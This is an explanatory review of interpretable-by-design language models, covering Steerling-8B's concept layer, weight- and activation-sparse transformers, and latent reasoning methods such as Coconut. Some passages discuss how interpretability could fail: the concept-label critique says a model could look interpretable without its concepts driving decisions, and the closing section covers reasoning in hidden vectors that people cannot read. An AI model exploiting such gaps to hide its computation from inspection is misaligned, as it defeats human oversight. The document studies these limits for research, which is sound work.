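- **Agreement.** The explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If a token's score changes by Δ and the explanation predicted Δ̂, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a chosen tolerance ξ.
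- **Validity.** The model's training covered the kind of change used in the test.
- **Interpretation.** The description that people read is true of the variable.
- **Coverage.** The variables account for at least a chosen fraction ζ of the output, and the developers report the rest.

Nativeness, agreement and validity concern what a variable does, while interpretation and coverage concern whether its label is accurate and how much it explains. A model can succeed on one group of criteria and fail on the other. For example, if a variable leaks, meaning that it carries information beyond the concept it is named for, an explanation may still correctly predict the effect of changing it, even though its label is misleading.

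The definition lets developers choose ξ and ζ, so a model could qualify even if its concepts explain very little. The important measurements are therefore its coverage and how much of that coverage comes from concepts people have named.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, partly so that researchers can validly measure how much each word in a prompt affected the answer. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model is trained to fill in tokens that a mask symbol has replaced. Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order. To measure a word's effect, researchers can replace it with the mask, which the model has processed throughout training. An ordinary autoregressive model has not been trained with a symbol that stands for a missing word.

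### Making a list of 33,732 concepts

The concept layer needs training text labelled with concepts, and Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts broad enough. They took 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and computer code, and cut them into 44 million short passages. An open language model from Mistral tagged each passage with words or short phrases, producing 14 million different tags.

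Software grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters. The researchers discarded about 17,000 clusters that a language model rated incoherent, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, on subjects such as state elections and Mediterranean cuisine. About 126 of them come from separate lists that cover tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to alignment. Science accounts for 38 per cent of the concepts because the list reflects the documents the researchers sampled.

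A smaller network then learned to assign these concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens. A language model rated the labels' relevance from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, while the smaller network's labels averaged 2.94 on passages it had not trained on. The researchers counted a score of 2 as a success because they preferred superfluous labels to missing ones. People in a small study found that the concept names fit the words associated with them well, but many of the labels that Steerling-8B trained on fit their passages only moderately well.

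### Splitting a score into three parts

In an ordinary model, the final list of numbers h goes straight to the layer that scores each possible token. Steerling-8B first writes h as a sum of three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The model computes the known part, k̂, by giving each named concept an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, multiplying it by that concept's direction Kᵢ (a list of numbers learned in training), and adding up the results. It computes the unknown part, û, in the same way, but from roughly 100,000 concepts that have no names in advance. The residual, ε, is whatever the known and unknown parts don't capture.

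The score of a token y is still h·W_y, with W_y the token's stored list. Because this operation is linear, the score splits exactly:

score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose these lists have only two numbers each, and the model is choosing between "goal" and "court". It has two named concepts, "football" and "law", and one unnamed concept.

- "Football" has direction (2, 0) and activation 0.9, and "law" has direction (0, 2) and activation 0.1. Together they give k̂ = (1.8, 0.2).
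- The unnamed concept has direction (1, 1) and activation 0.5, so û = (0.5, 0.5).
- If h = (2.5, 1.0), the residual is ε = (0.2, 0.3).

Let W be (2, −1) for "goal" and (0.5, 1.5) for "court".

| Token | Known concepts | Unknown concept | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goal" | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| "court" | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.75 |

The model scores "goal" above "court". Within the known part of the score for "goal", "football" contributes 3.6 and "law" contributes −0.2. If someone sets "football" to zero and changes nothing else, the score for "goal" falls to 0.4. The score for "court" falls by only 0.9, to 1.85, so "court" now scores higher. Anyone could have predicted this from the split, as the agreement condition requires.

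But an exact split doesn't show that the model depends on its concepts. The residual is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to h. If the concepts were badly chosen, or their activations random, the residual would make up the difference and the model would output the same scores. A classifier with a strict concept bottleneck has no residual to do this. Steerling-8B's concept layer therefore places no firm limit on what the model can compute, and its effect depends on how the developers train the model.

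### Training the parts to do their jobs

Madsen and colleagues added three losses to the usual one for predicting tokens. The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where, so the model combines its activations at the passage's masked tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₜ)

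If "football" has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three masked tokens, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. The loss is small if the passage has the label "football" and larger if it doesn't.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match whatever part of h the known concepts leave unexplained. If they did this perfectly, and the model predicted the known concepts correctly, the residual would be zero. The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating what the known ones represent. It penalises only linear relationships, and Mahinpei and colleagues had found that variables in a bottleneck can be uncorrelated and still leak information. Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is enough to separate contributions to the score, because the final layer is linear. But linear independence doesn't guarantee that a variable carries only information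 about the concept it is named after.

Two other measures make the model rely on its concepts. During training, the researchers randomly deleted parts of the residual, at a rate of 10 per cent at first and 30 per cent later, so that the model couldn't depend on it completely. They also replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, always at the start of training and about half the time by the end of the main run. Using the labels kept early mistakes from disrupting the final layer. It also limited leakage, because the model can add extra information to its own predictions but not to the labels.

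The model has no labels when people use it, so the researchers phased out the replacement during a final training stage of 150 billion tokens. However, this removed a safeguard against leakage.

### How much of the output comes from concepts?

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of the output that concepts explain by adding up the absolute sizes of the three terms in a token's score:

concept contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

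Steerling-8B averages 0.876 on this measure after its final stage of pretraining, but that figure combines named and unknown concepts without showing how much each contributes. In the toy example, the concept contribution for "court" is 2.2 / 2.75, or 0.8, but the named concepts alone account for only 0.44. The unknown concepts could account for much of Steerling-8B's score, because they are trained to capture whatever the named ones miss and because the final model uses up to 128 of them per token, but only 32 named ones.

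People can sometimes name the unknown concepts after training. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, updated 2026), an essay by Guide Labs' chief executive, mentions one for British spelling, one for broken text encoding and one for "you" in six languages. But only the concepts named before training are translatable by design, because naming a concept afterwards is post-hoc explanation and carries the same risk of a plausible but wrong description as naming an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

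The measure can also overstate the effect of concepts, because it counts terms that cancel each other out. If the known concepts added 5 to a score, the unknown ones subtracted 5, and the residual added 1, the concept contribution would be 10/11, or 0.91, even though the net score would be the same with the residual alone.

Removing the residual is a more direct test. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reported that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues, however, kept the residual because removing it reduced capability too much in one of their design trials, which used models with about 1 billion parameters. Both results can be true, since the smaller models may have depended more on the residual, and benchmarks can miss damage that shows up in training loss. In either case, the design that Guide Labs scaled up includes a residual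 that lets information bypass its concepts.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, the researchers trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without it. For each type, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets, giving smaller models more text so that the total compute stayed about the same. They estimated the lowest loss L possible at each budget C and fitted a power law, L = aCᵅ. A more negative α means that loss falls faster as compute increases. In a separate fit, they estimated the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

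| Type of model | α (90% interval) | Loss floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

According to these fits, ten times as much compute reduces an autoregressive model's loss by 13 per cent without concepts and 15 per cent with them. It reduces a diffusion model's loss by 11 per cent without concepts and 15 per cent with them.

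The fitted slopes differ between models with and without concepts, and for each type of model the two intervals don't overlap. The company's online summary of the research nevertheless says that the models with concepts follow the others with "the same slope and a small constant gap". The paper itself instead describes a small, fixed shift in the exponents, which, taken literally, would mean that the gap keeps closing until the models with concepts overtake the others.

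Madsen and colleagues don't claim this will happen. They point out that the list of concepts is the same length for every model, so it takes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The smallest models do badly because they have so few parameters left for everything else, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

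This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the evidence for a fixed penalty. Part of the gap closes because the list takes up a smaller share of each larger model, and that effect fades once the share is negligible. We can't tell from the fits whether the remaining gap would then stay constant, shrink or grow. The estimated floors don't answer this either, because their intervals are very wide. Adding concepts also appears to lower the floor by about 0.7, and there is no obvious reason why a constraint should make text more predictable in the limit. The results are evidence against a penalty that rises steeply over the range tested, since that would probably have made the slopes shallower.

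The researchers also used their smaller diffusion models with concepts to predict Steerling-8B's loss. A power law with a floor predicted 2.61, much closer to the actual 2.72 than the 2.25 predicted by a simple power law. The remaining gap of 0.11 isn't negligible, because closing it at the fitted slope of −0.072 would take about 1.8 times as much compute, and more if progress slows near the floor. The prediction also doesn't show how much the concepts hurt performance, because all the models compared have them.

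### Do larger models become easier to understand?

The paper's more surprising claim is that interpretability improves with scale. As compute increased, the models with concepts became better at detecting the labelled concepts, the known and unknown parts overlapped less, and less of the output came from the residual. Each named concept's direction also matched its name better. To measure this match, the researchers listed the tokens whose scores each direction raised most, and a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well those tokens fit the name.

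Steerling-8B scored 3.77 on that test, close to the 3.87 predicted from smaller models. Its concept contribution was 0.876, somewhat below the predicted 0.915. Its overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55. Madsen and colleagues present this as better than expected, because the prediction was 2.16. But they also made a prediction that accounted for the numbers of parameters and tokens separately, and it fitted the small models' results more closely. That prediction was 0.62, so Steerling-8B did considerably worse than it.

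The trend wasn't steady within a single training run either, as the overlap rose sharply in the last third of Steerling-8B's main run. The researchers attribute this partly to a schedule that masked a growing share of the text, up to about 80 per cent, and partly to using the labelled concepts less often. Neither problem had appeared in their small-scale trials. The final stage of training reduced the overlap by 19 per cent.

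These measures show that, in larger models, the concept layer works more as its designers intended. They don't test whether people understand larger models better.

### How capable is Steerling-8B?

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B, which averages 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, with six open models of similar size. In their online summary, they estimate the other models' training compute as multiples of Steerling-8B's.

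| Model | Training compute | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

The six models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 6 points, or 11 per cent, behind. It beats two models that used about twice its compute. But none of the six is a matched baseline, because they differ from Steerling-8B in both data and compute. Most of their scores also come from their own developers' reports.

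LLaDA 8B is the model most similar to Steerling-8B, since it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice the compute. It scores 10 points higher on average. The two are almost equal on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 70.3 for Steerling-8B and 70.5 for LLaDA. LLaDA leads by 65.9 to 46.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 70.3 to 44.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

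Much of that shortfall may come from ordinary training choices rather than from the use of concepts. Only a little over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in Steerling-8B's main run were mathematics or code. The masking schedule also hurt the model late in that run, when its MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. Better data and a gentler masking schedule in the final stage raised MMLU by 17 points and GSM8K by 30.

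The gap was wider after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, it averaged 33.6, while LLaDA averaged 54.7 and the five comparison models together averaged 45.4. The developers used different instruction data, which may explain part of the gap.

### Steering the model through its concepts

If a model depends on its concepts, people should be able to control it by changing them. To make Steerling-8B write about a concept, the researchers add that concept's direction to the model's activations at several layers before the concept layer. The toy example's exact arithmetic no longer applies, because later layers transform the added numbers in ways people can't easily follow.

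The test used 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept was present and one for quality. The harmonic mean combines the two ratings and is low if either one is low.

| Method | Concept present | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
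| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the final stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, steering added more of the concept to the text than prompting did, but made the writing worse. Steering failed for some less common concepts, and roughly a third never activated however strongly the researchers steered. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model was never trained with added directions, so the edits did not meet the condition for being valid.

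They fixed this with four short phases of extra training on about 400 million tokens, labelled to show which words expressed each concept. They added a concept's direction at the relevant words and trained the model to activate the concept there and to favour words associated with it. In a separate trial where this training was the only change, the harmonic mean rose from 1.09 to 1.19 and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

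Steering in the final model scored about the same as prompting had before the final stage, but that stage may have made prompting more effective. Because the repair trained the model to respond to added directions, successful steering is also weaker evidence that the model uses those directions in the same way when nobody is steering it.

Suppressing a concept caused a different problem. Each direction raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it can raise the scores of unrelated words. When the researchers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", the scores of "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. They therefore subtract only the direction's positive effects.

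Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80 to 29 per cent, a larger reduction than training on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. If this result holds up, it would be a strong practical reason to build models this way. In the same essay, Adebayo says that the company can trace which training documents "drove" an output. The technical paper describes only a search for training passages that resemble the output, and explicitly doesn't claim that they influenced it.

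### Criticism from outside the company

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the scaling results or Steerling-8B's interpretability scores. Outside criticism is also limited. One short forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes the design as essentially a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before its final layer. The post raises the concern that training the model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. It calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on feedback from the tool that people use to inspect it. Such training may teach the model to score well on the tool without becoming easier to understand.

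The criticism is partly wrong, because the concepts' terms are part of every score, and changing one changes the score by a predictable amount. But the model could still make most of its decisions in earlier layers, pass the results through the unknown concepts or the residual, and activate the named concepts mainly because training rewards it for doing so.

Guide Labs has released Steerling-8B's weights, so other researchers could measure how much the named concepts contribute on their own. Measuring how much performance a model of this size loses by using the concepts would take much more computing, because someone would have to train the same model without them. Steerling-8B's main training run took 320 graphics processors about 21 days.

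## Does simplifying a network's structure make its concepts readable?

Steerling-8B's developers had to list its concepts before they could train it. Researchers who instead constrain a network's structure, for example by allowing each neuron only a few connections, don't need a list. They look for the network's concepts after training and hope the constraint has stopped the network from mixing several concepts in one neuron.

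### Why one neuron responds to several things

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron that responds to cats' heads, paws and the fronts of cars. The most popular explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features, "cat", "car" and "law". It can use the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's pattern, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only "cat" is present, the activations are (1, 0). The total for "cat" is 1 and the other two totals are −0.5, which become 0, so there is no error. If "cat" and "car" are both present, the activations add up to (0.5,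 0.87) and both readings fall to 0.5.

The network can tolerate such errors if features rarely occur together. But the first neuron is now nonzero for all three features, so no single name fits it.

Sparsity is meant to discourage superposition, in which features are spread across shared neurons. If only a few neurons can be active at once, a feature spread across many of them gets lost. If each neuron has only a few connections, it must use five of them to read a feature spread over five neurons, but only one if the feature has its own neuron. But superposition lets a small network do the work of a larger one, so a network without it may need many more neurons.

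### Anthropic's softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to discourage superposition by changing the activation function, the simple function that turns each neuron's sum into its activation. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each number by its share of the layer's total after exponentiation:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

A feature with its own neuron barely changes, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays close to (4, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size, from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

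Some of the researchers then inspected neurons from models with and without SoLU, not knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 per cent of neurons were interpretable with SoLU, compared with about 35 per cent without it. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 42 per cent with SoLU and 33 per cent without. The researchers looked at 60 neurons from each model, so the difference in the largest model is about five neurons and could be chance.

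On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size, recovered the lost performance. The models then performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

However, rescaling can undo the suppression. If SoLU shrinks a spread-out feature and nothing else in the layer is large, normalisation enlarges it again. Elhage and colleagues worried that their models were passing hidden features through the layer this way. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and unblinded, but its result fits the theory. Someone who inspected only the pre-normalisation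 activations could believe they understood the layer while missing features that the model needed.

The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active may have several others when weakly active.

### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began training with all the weights available and usually reduced the number over the first half. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse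 circuits* (2025), each neuron in such a model has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands for an ordinary neuron.

The researchers also kept only a quarter of the activations at many points in the network. They left one part dense, a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. People can read this table easily, and it means the sparse weights don't have to memorise common token pairs.

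They then looked for circuits, the small parts of a model that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, a pruning program learned which nodes to keep and froze the others at their average activation over the training text. A node is a neuron or a point where a layer reads or writes a number. The program minimised a combination of task error and the number of nodes kept, to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities the circuit gives to the right answers is about 86 per cent.

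One task was to close a string. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but a string must end with the kind that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
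3. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

The circuit could do the task with everything else frozen, and the model did badly when the researchers removed only the circuit. But the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some nodes, but not all, kept the same meaning across all the training text.

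A bracket-counting circuit provides stronger evidence that the researchers understood what they had found. A nested Python list needs two closing brackets where a flat list needs one. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

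The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day's work. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

### How much performance sparse weights cost

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss, when both circuits did the tasks equally well. But Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as an equally capable dense model. This penalty is much larger than the one Guide Labs found for Steerling-8B's concept layer, and it rules out the design for the most capable models.

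Much of the penalty comes from hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits built for such blocks and about 60 trillion in its other circuits. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but think sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

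Larger models offer a better trade-off between readable circuits and capability. If the total number of parameters stays fixed, setting more of them to zero produces smaller circuits but a higher training loss. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed and the network gets wider, circuits shrink and the loss falls, because the same number of connections can be placed in more positions. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, far fewer than the roughly 8 billion parameters in Steerling-8B.

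They therefore suggest using sparse models to study ordinary dense ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translated between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of an opening quotation mark from double to single and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single closing mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a special model as a downside the team accepts to get clean circuits.

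### Does the full model use the circuit?

A small circuit that performs a task is a faithful explanation only if the full model performs the task the same way. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, with mixed results on a third. But the pruning method could also find circuits for things the model didn't do.

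In one test, Drori pruned the model to follow a nonsense rule, continuing "when Leo…" sentences with "is" after the comma and "when Mia…" sentences with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Deleting some nodes changes what the remaining ones do, so a program that can choose among thousands of deletions can assemble a circuit that the full model never used.

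Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The examples used for pruning always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's sex or by taking the opposite of the second person's. When both people were the same sex, only the first strategy worked. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent in these cases, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero.

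Drori froze deleted nodes at zero instead of at their averages, which made the circuits smaller and may have made them less faithful. Drori's results therefore don't show how often OpenAI's circuits are misleading. Drori attributes the misleading circuits to the pruning method, not to sparse training. The bracket result is less open to this criticism, because Gao and colleagues confirmed their prediction on the unpruned model.

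Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied one weight at a time instead of pruning. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". They tested each rule on new text by setting the weight to zero and restoring it only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent. Rules that applied to over half the text didn't count.

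About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled in an OpenAI model had a rule that passed reliably, as did 9.6 per cent in Drori's sparse model. The figure was only 1.5 per cent in Drori's dense model, which has the same architecture and training text as the sparse one, so the improvement very probably comes from sparsity. Still, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. Some may have followed rules that the method couldn't express, since its rules could refer only to nearby words, not to meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes.

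### Limiting how many neurons are active

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied a stricter version of the approach behind SoLU to a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons outside its attention heads, and only the eight most active can pass on a value for any token. As in the tests of sparse autoencoders, a language model used a description of each neuron to predict which passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time for this model's neurons, compared with 60 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 67 per cent for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

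The dense model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that larger models could add neurons without a proportional increase in compute, as many commercial models already do by using only some of their parameters at a time. Their design doesn't do this, because it has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight. The test also gives more weight to strong activations, so it has some of the weakness that Elhage and colleagues later recognized in theirs.

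The model can be used to test the idea of superposition. In a smaller, dense layer trained to imitate one of the sparse layers, each neuron mixed together about 150 of the sparse ones.

Ordinary models may need less simplification than this work assumes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with the features found by sparse autoencoders. That weakens the case for accepting a hundredfold penalty to get small circuits, although a small circuit can still contain neurons that respond to several things.

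### Parts without names

Even if sparsity gave each feature its own neuron, people might not recognise the feature. Elhage and colleagues mention that some puzzling neurons may represent a single feature that is hard for people to understand. They suggest this may be one reason SoLU did poorly in their largest model, whose neurons seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

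The experiments so far provide little evidence about such cases. A programmer could state the rule for each of OpenAI's 20 tasks before looking inside the model, and children's stories contain few ideas that lack a name. Researchers also name the parts only after training, so the names can be wrong, as can the names given to Steerling-8B's unknown concepts.

In a sparse chess network, for example, one neuron might represent the manoeuvre that Schut and colleagues struggled to put into words. Researchers could trace the neuron's few connections and learn to predict when it activates, but they would still have to work out what it means in chess.

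## What does it cost to keep reasoning in human language?

Natural language is the largest set of concepts that people share, and they can combine words to describe things that no single word covers. A language model that writes a chain of thought expresses its intermediate results in these concepts, whereas a sparse network may contain parts that nobody can name. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would state its hypotheses in language or logic, would have the same advantage.

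A chain of thought constrains how results pass from one step to the next, but not how the model computes each step. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) describes a thought experiment by researchers at Bar-Ilan University that illustrates this. Someone is solving a problem at a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds, and can write only one word before each lapse. The words help them reach the solution, but don't record the ten seconds of thought behind each word.

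### How much a token can carry

One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits of information. The model chooses that token using its final hidden vector, which is a list of numbers. If the vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much as the token.

In practice, both figures are too high. A token that the model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a token with a 50 per cent probability carries only one bit. The hidden vector also holds less than its maximum, because small changes to its numbers often don't affect what the network does next.

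The comparison sets an upper limit on how much information a model could lose by writing a token instead of passing on the hidden vector, but it doesn't show that the model loses anything it needs. To multiply 37 by 48, for example, a model can write 1,480 and 296 and then add them. Any whole number below 10,000 fits in 14 bits, so the rest of the vector is irrelevant to the sum. When a step needs more information, the model can write more tokens. Recording 20 yes-or-no facts takes at most 20 words, so the model can avoid a wrong answer by using more time and computing power.

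Information can also pass between steps without being written down. A transformer stores some of its activations for earlier tokens, and its attention heads can copy from them. But this information only moves up through the layers. In a model with 50 layers, later tokens can use a result from layer 30 only from layer 31 onwards, so the model has to write the result down for the first layer to work on it. If each layer does one step, a calculation with more than 50 steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through a written token at least once.

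Language is therefore most likely to limit a model when a long calculation depends on something that is hard to put into words. The AlphaZero manoeuvre that researchers struggled to describe might be an example, at least until people and machines have a word for it. Whether such cases are common enough to matter is an empirical question.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model doesn't have to write down its reasoning steps. Normally, a model uses its last hidden state, h, to choose a token, then takes that token's embedding as its next input. Their method, Coconut, skips the token and feeds h back in directly. The model does this a fixed number of times after reading the question, then returns to words. They call each vector it feeds back a "continuous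 thought".

Training began with ordinary written solutions. In later stages, vectors called continuous thoughts replaced the first written step, then the first two, and so on. The training loss counted only the remaining text, so training did not push a vector to represent the words it had replaced, only to help the model predict what came next.

The base model was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The tests were the GSM8k mathematics problems and two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories. ProsQA, the harder puzzle set, requires the model to find a path through linked statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of tokens and continuous thoughts in brackets.

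| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Coconut's training stages, no continuous thoughts | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |
| Answer only | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues attribute the gain to a kind of search. When they made the model return to words after one continuous thought, it spread its probability over several possible next steps, with 0.33 on the likeliest. After two continuous thoughts, it gave 0.87 to a category that it could reach only through a different first step from the one it had rated likeliest. A written solution that commits to one path can't switch to another in this way, although a longer one could list several candidates.

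But most of the gain seems to come from gradually removing the written steps during training, not from the search. A model that went through the same stages without any continuous thoughts scored 95.5, only 1.5 points lower. The gain is therefore weak evidence that vectors are better than words for planning.

The result was the opposite on GSM8k. Coconut scored much lower without its continuous thoughts, so they clearly helped, but written reasoning still scored 8.8 points higher than Coconut. Coconut took only a third as many steps, though. In these experiments, reasoning in words took longer, but it gave better answers on the task closest to ordinary use.

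Coconut is also harder to train. A model can process all the tokens of a written solution at once, but it has to compute continuous thoughts one after another. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages that start from written solutions and trained directly on continuous thoughts, the model did no better than one that only gave answers.

The vectors were partly readable. When the researchers converted the first continuous thought for one mathematics problem into its most likely tokens, they found intermediate values from the calculation. But this explains only one example after the fact, and nothing in the training ensures that a vector will have a translation.

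### Larger models and recurrent depth

Open research on this kind of reasoning has been slow to move to larger models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Coconut and CODI, which trains a model to match the internal states of another model that reasons in words. The largest model in the paper has 4 billion parameters, half as many as Steerling-8B.

The best-known step in this direction by a frontier developer is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), an anonymous source told *The Information* that Astra uses recurrent depth. A model with this design runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. These extra steps can let a smaller, cheaper model perform like a larger one. Astra still writes a chain of thought, unlike a model that reasons only in "neuralese",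 the nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If, for example, GPT-4 could do 100 dependent steps before writing a token, a calculation of 1,000 steps would need at least 10 tokens. A model twice as deep would need at least five, so it could leave half of those intermediate results unwritten. Pachocki's figure doesn't show how much capability OpenAI gained in exchange. Measuring that would require comparing Astra with a matched model that lacks the repeated layers.

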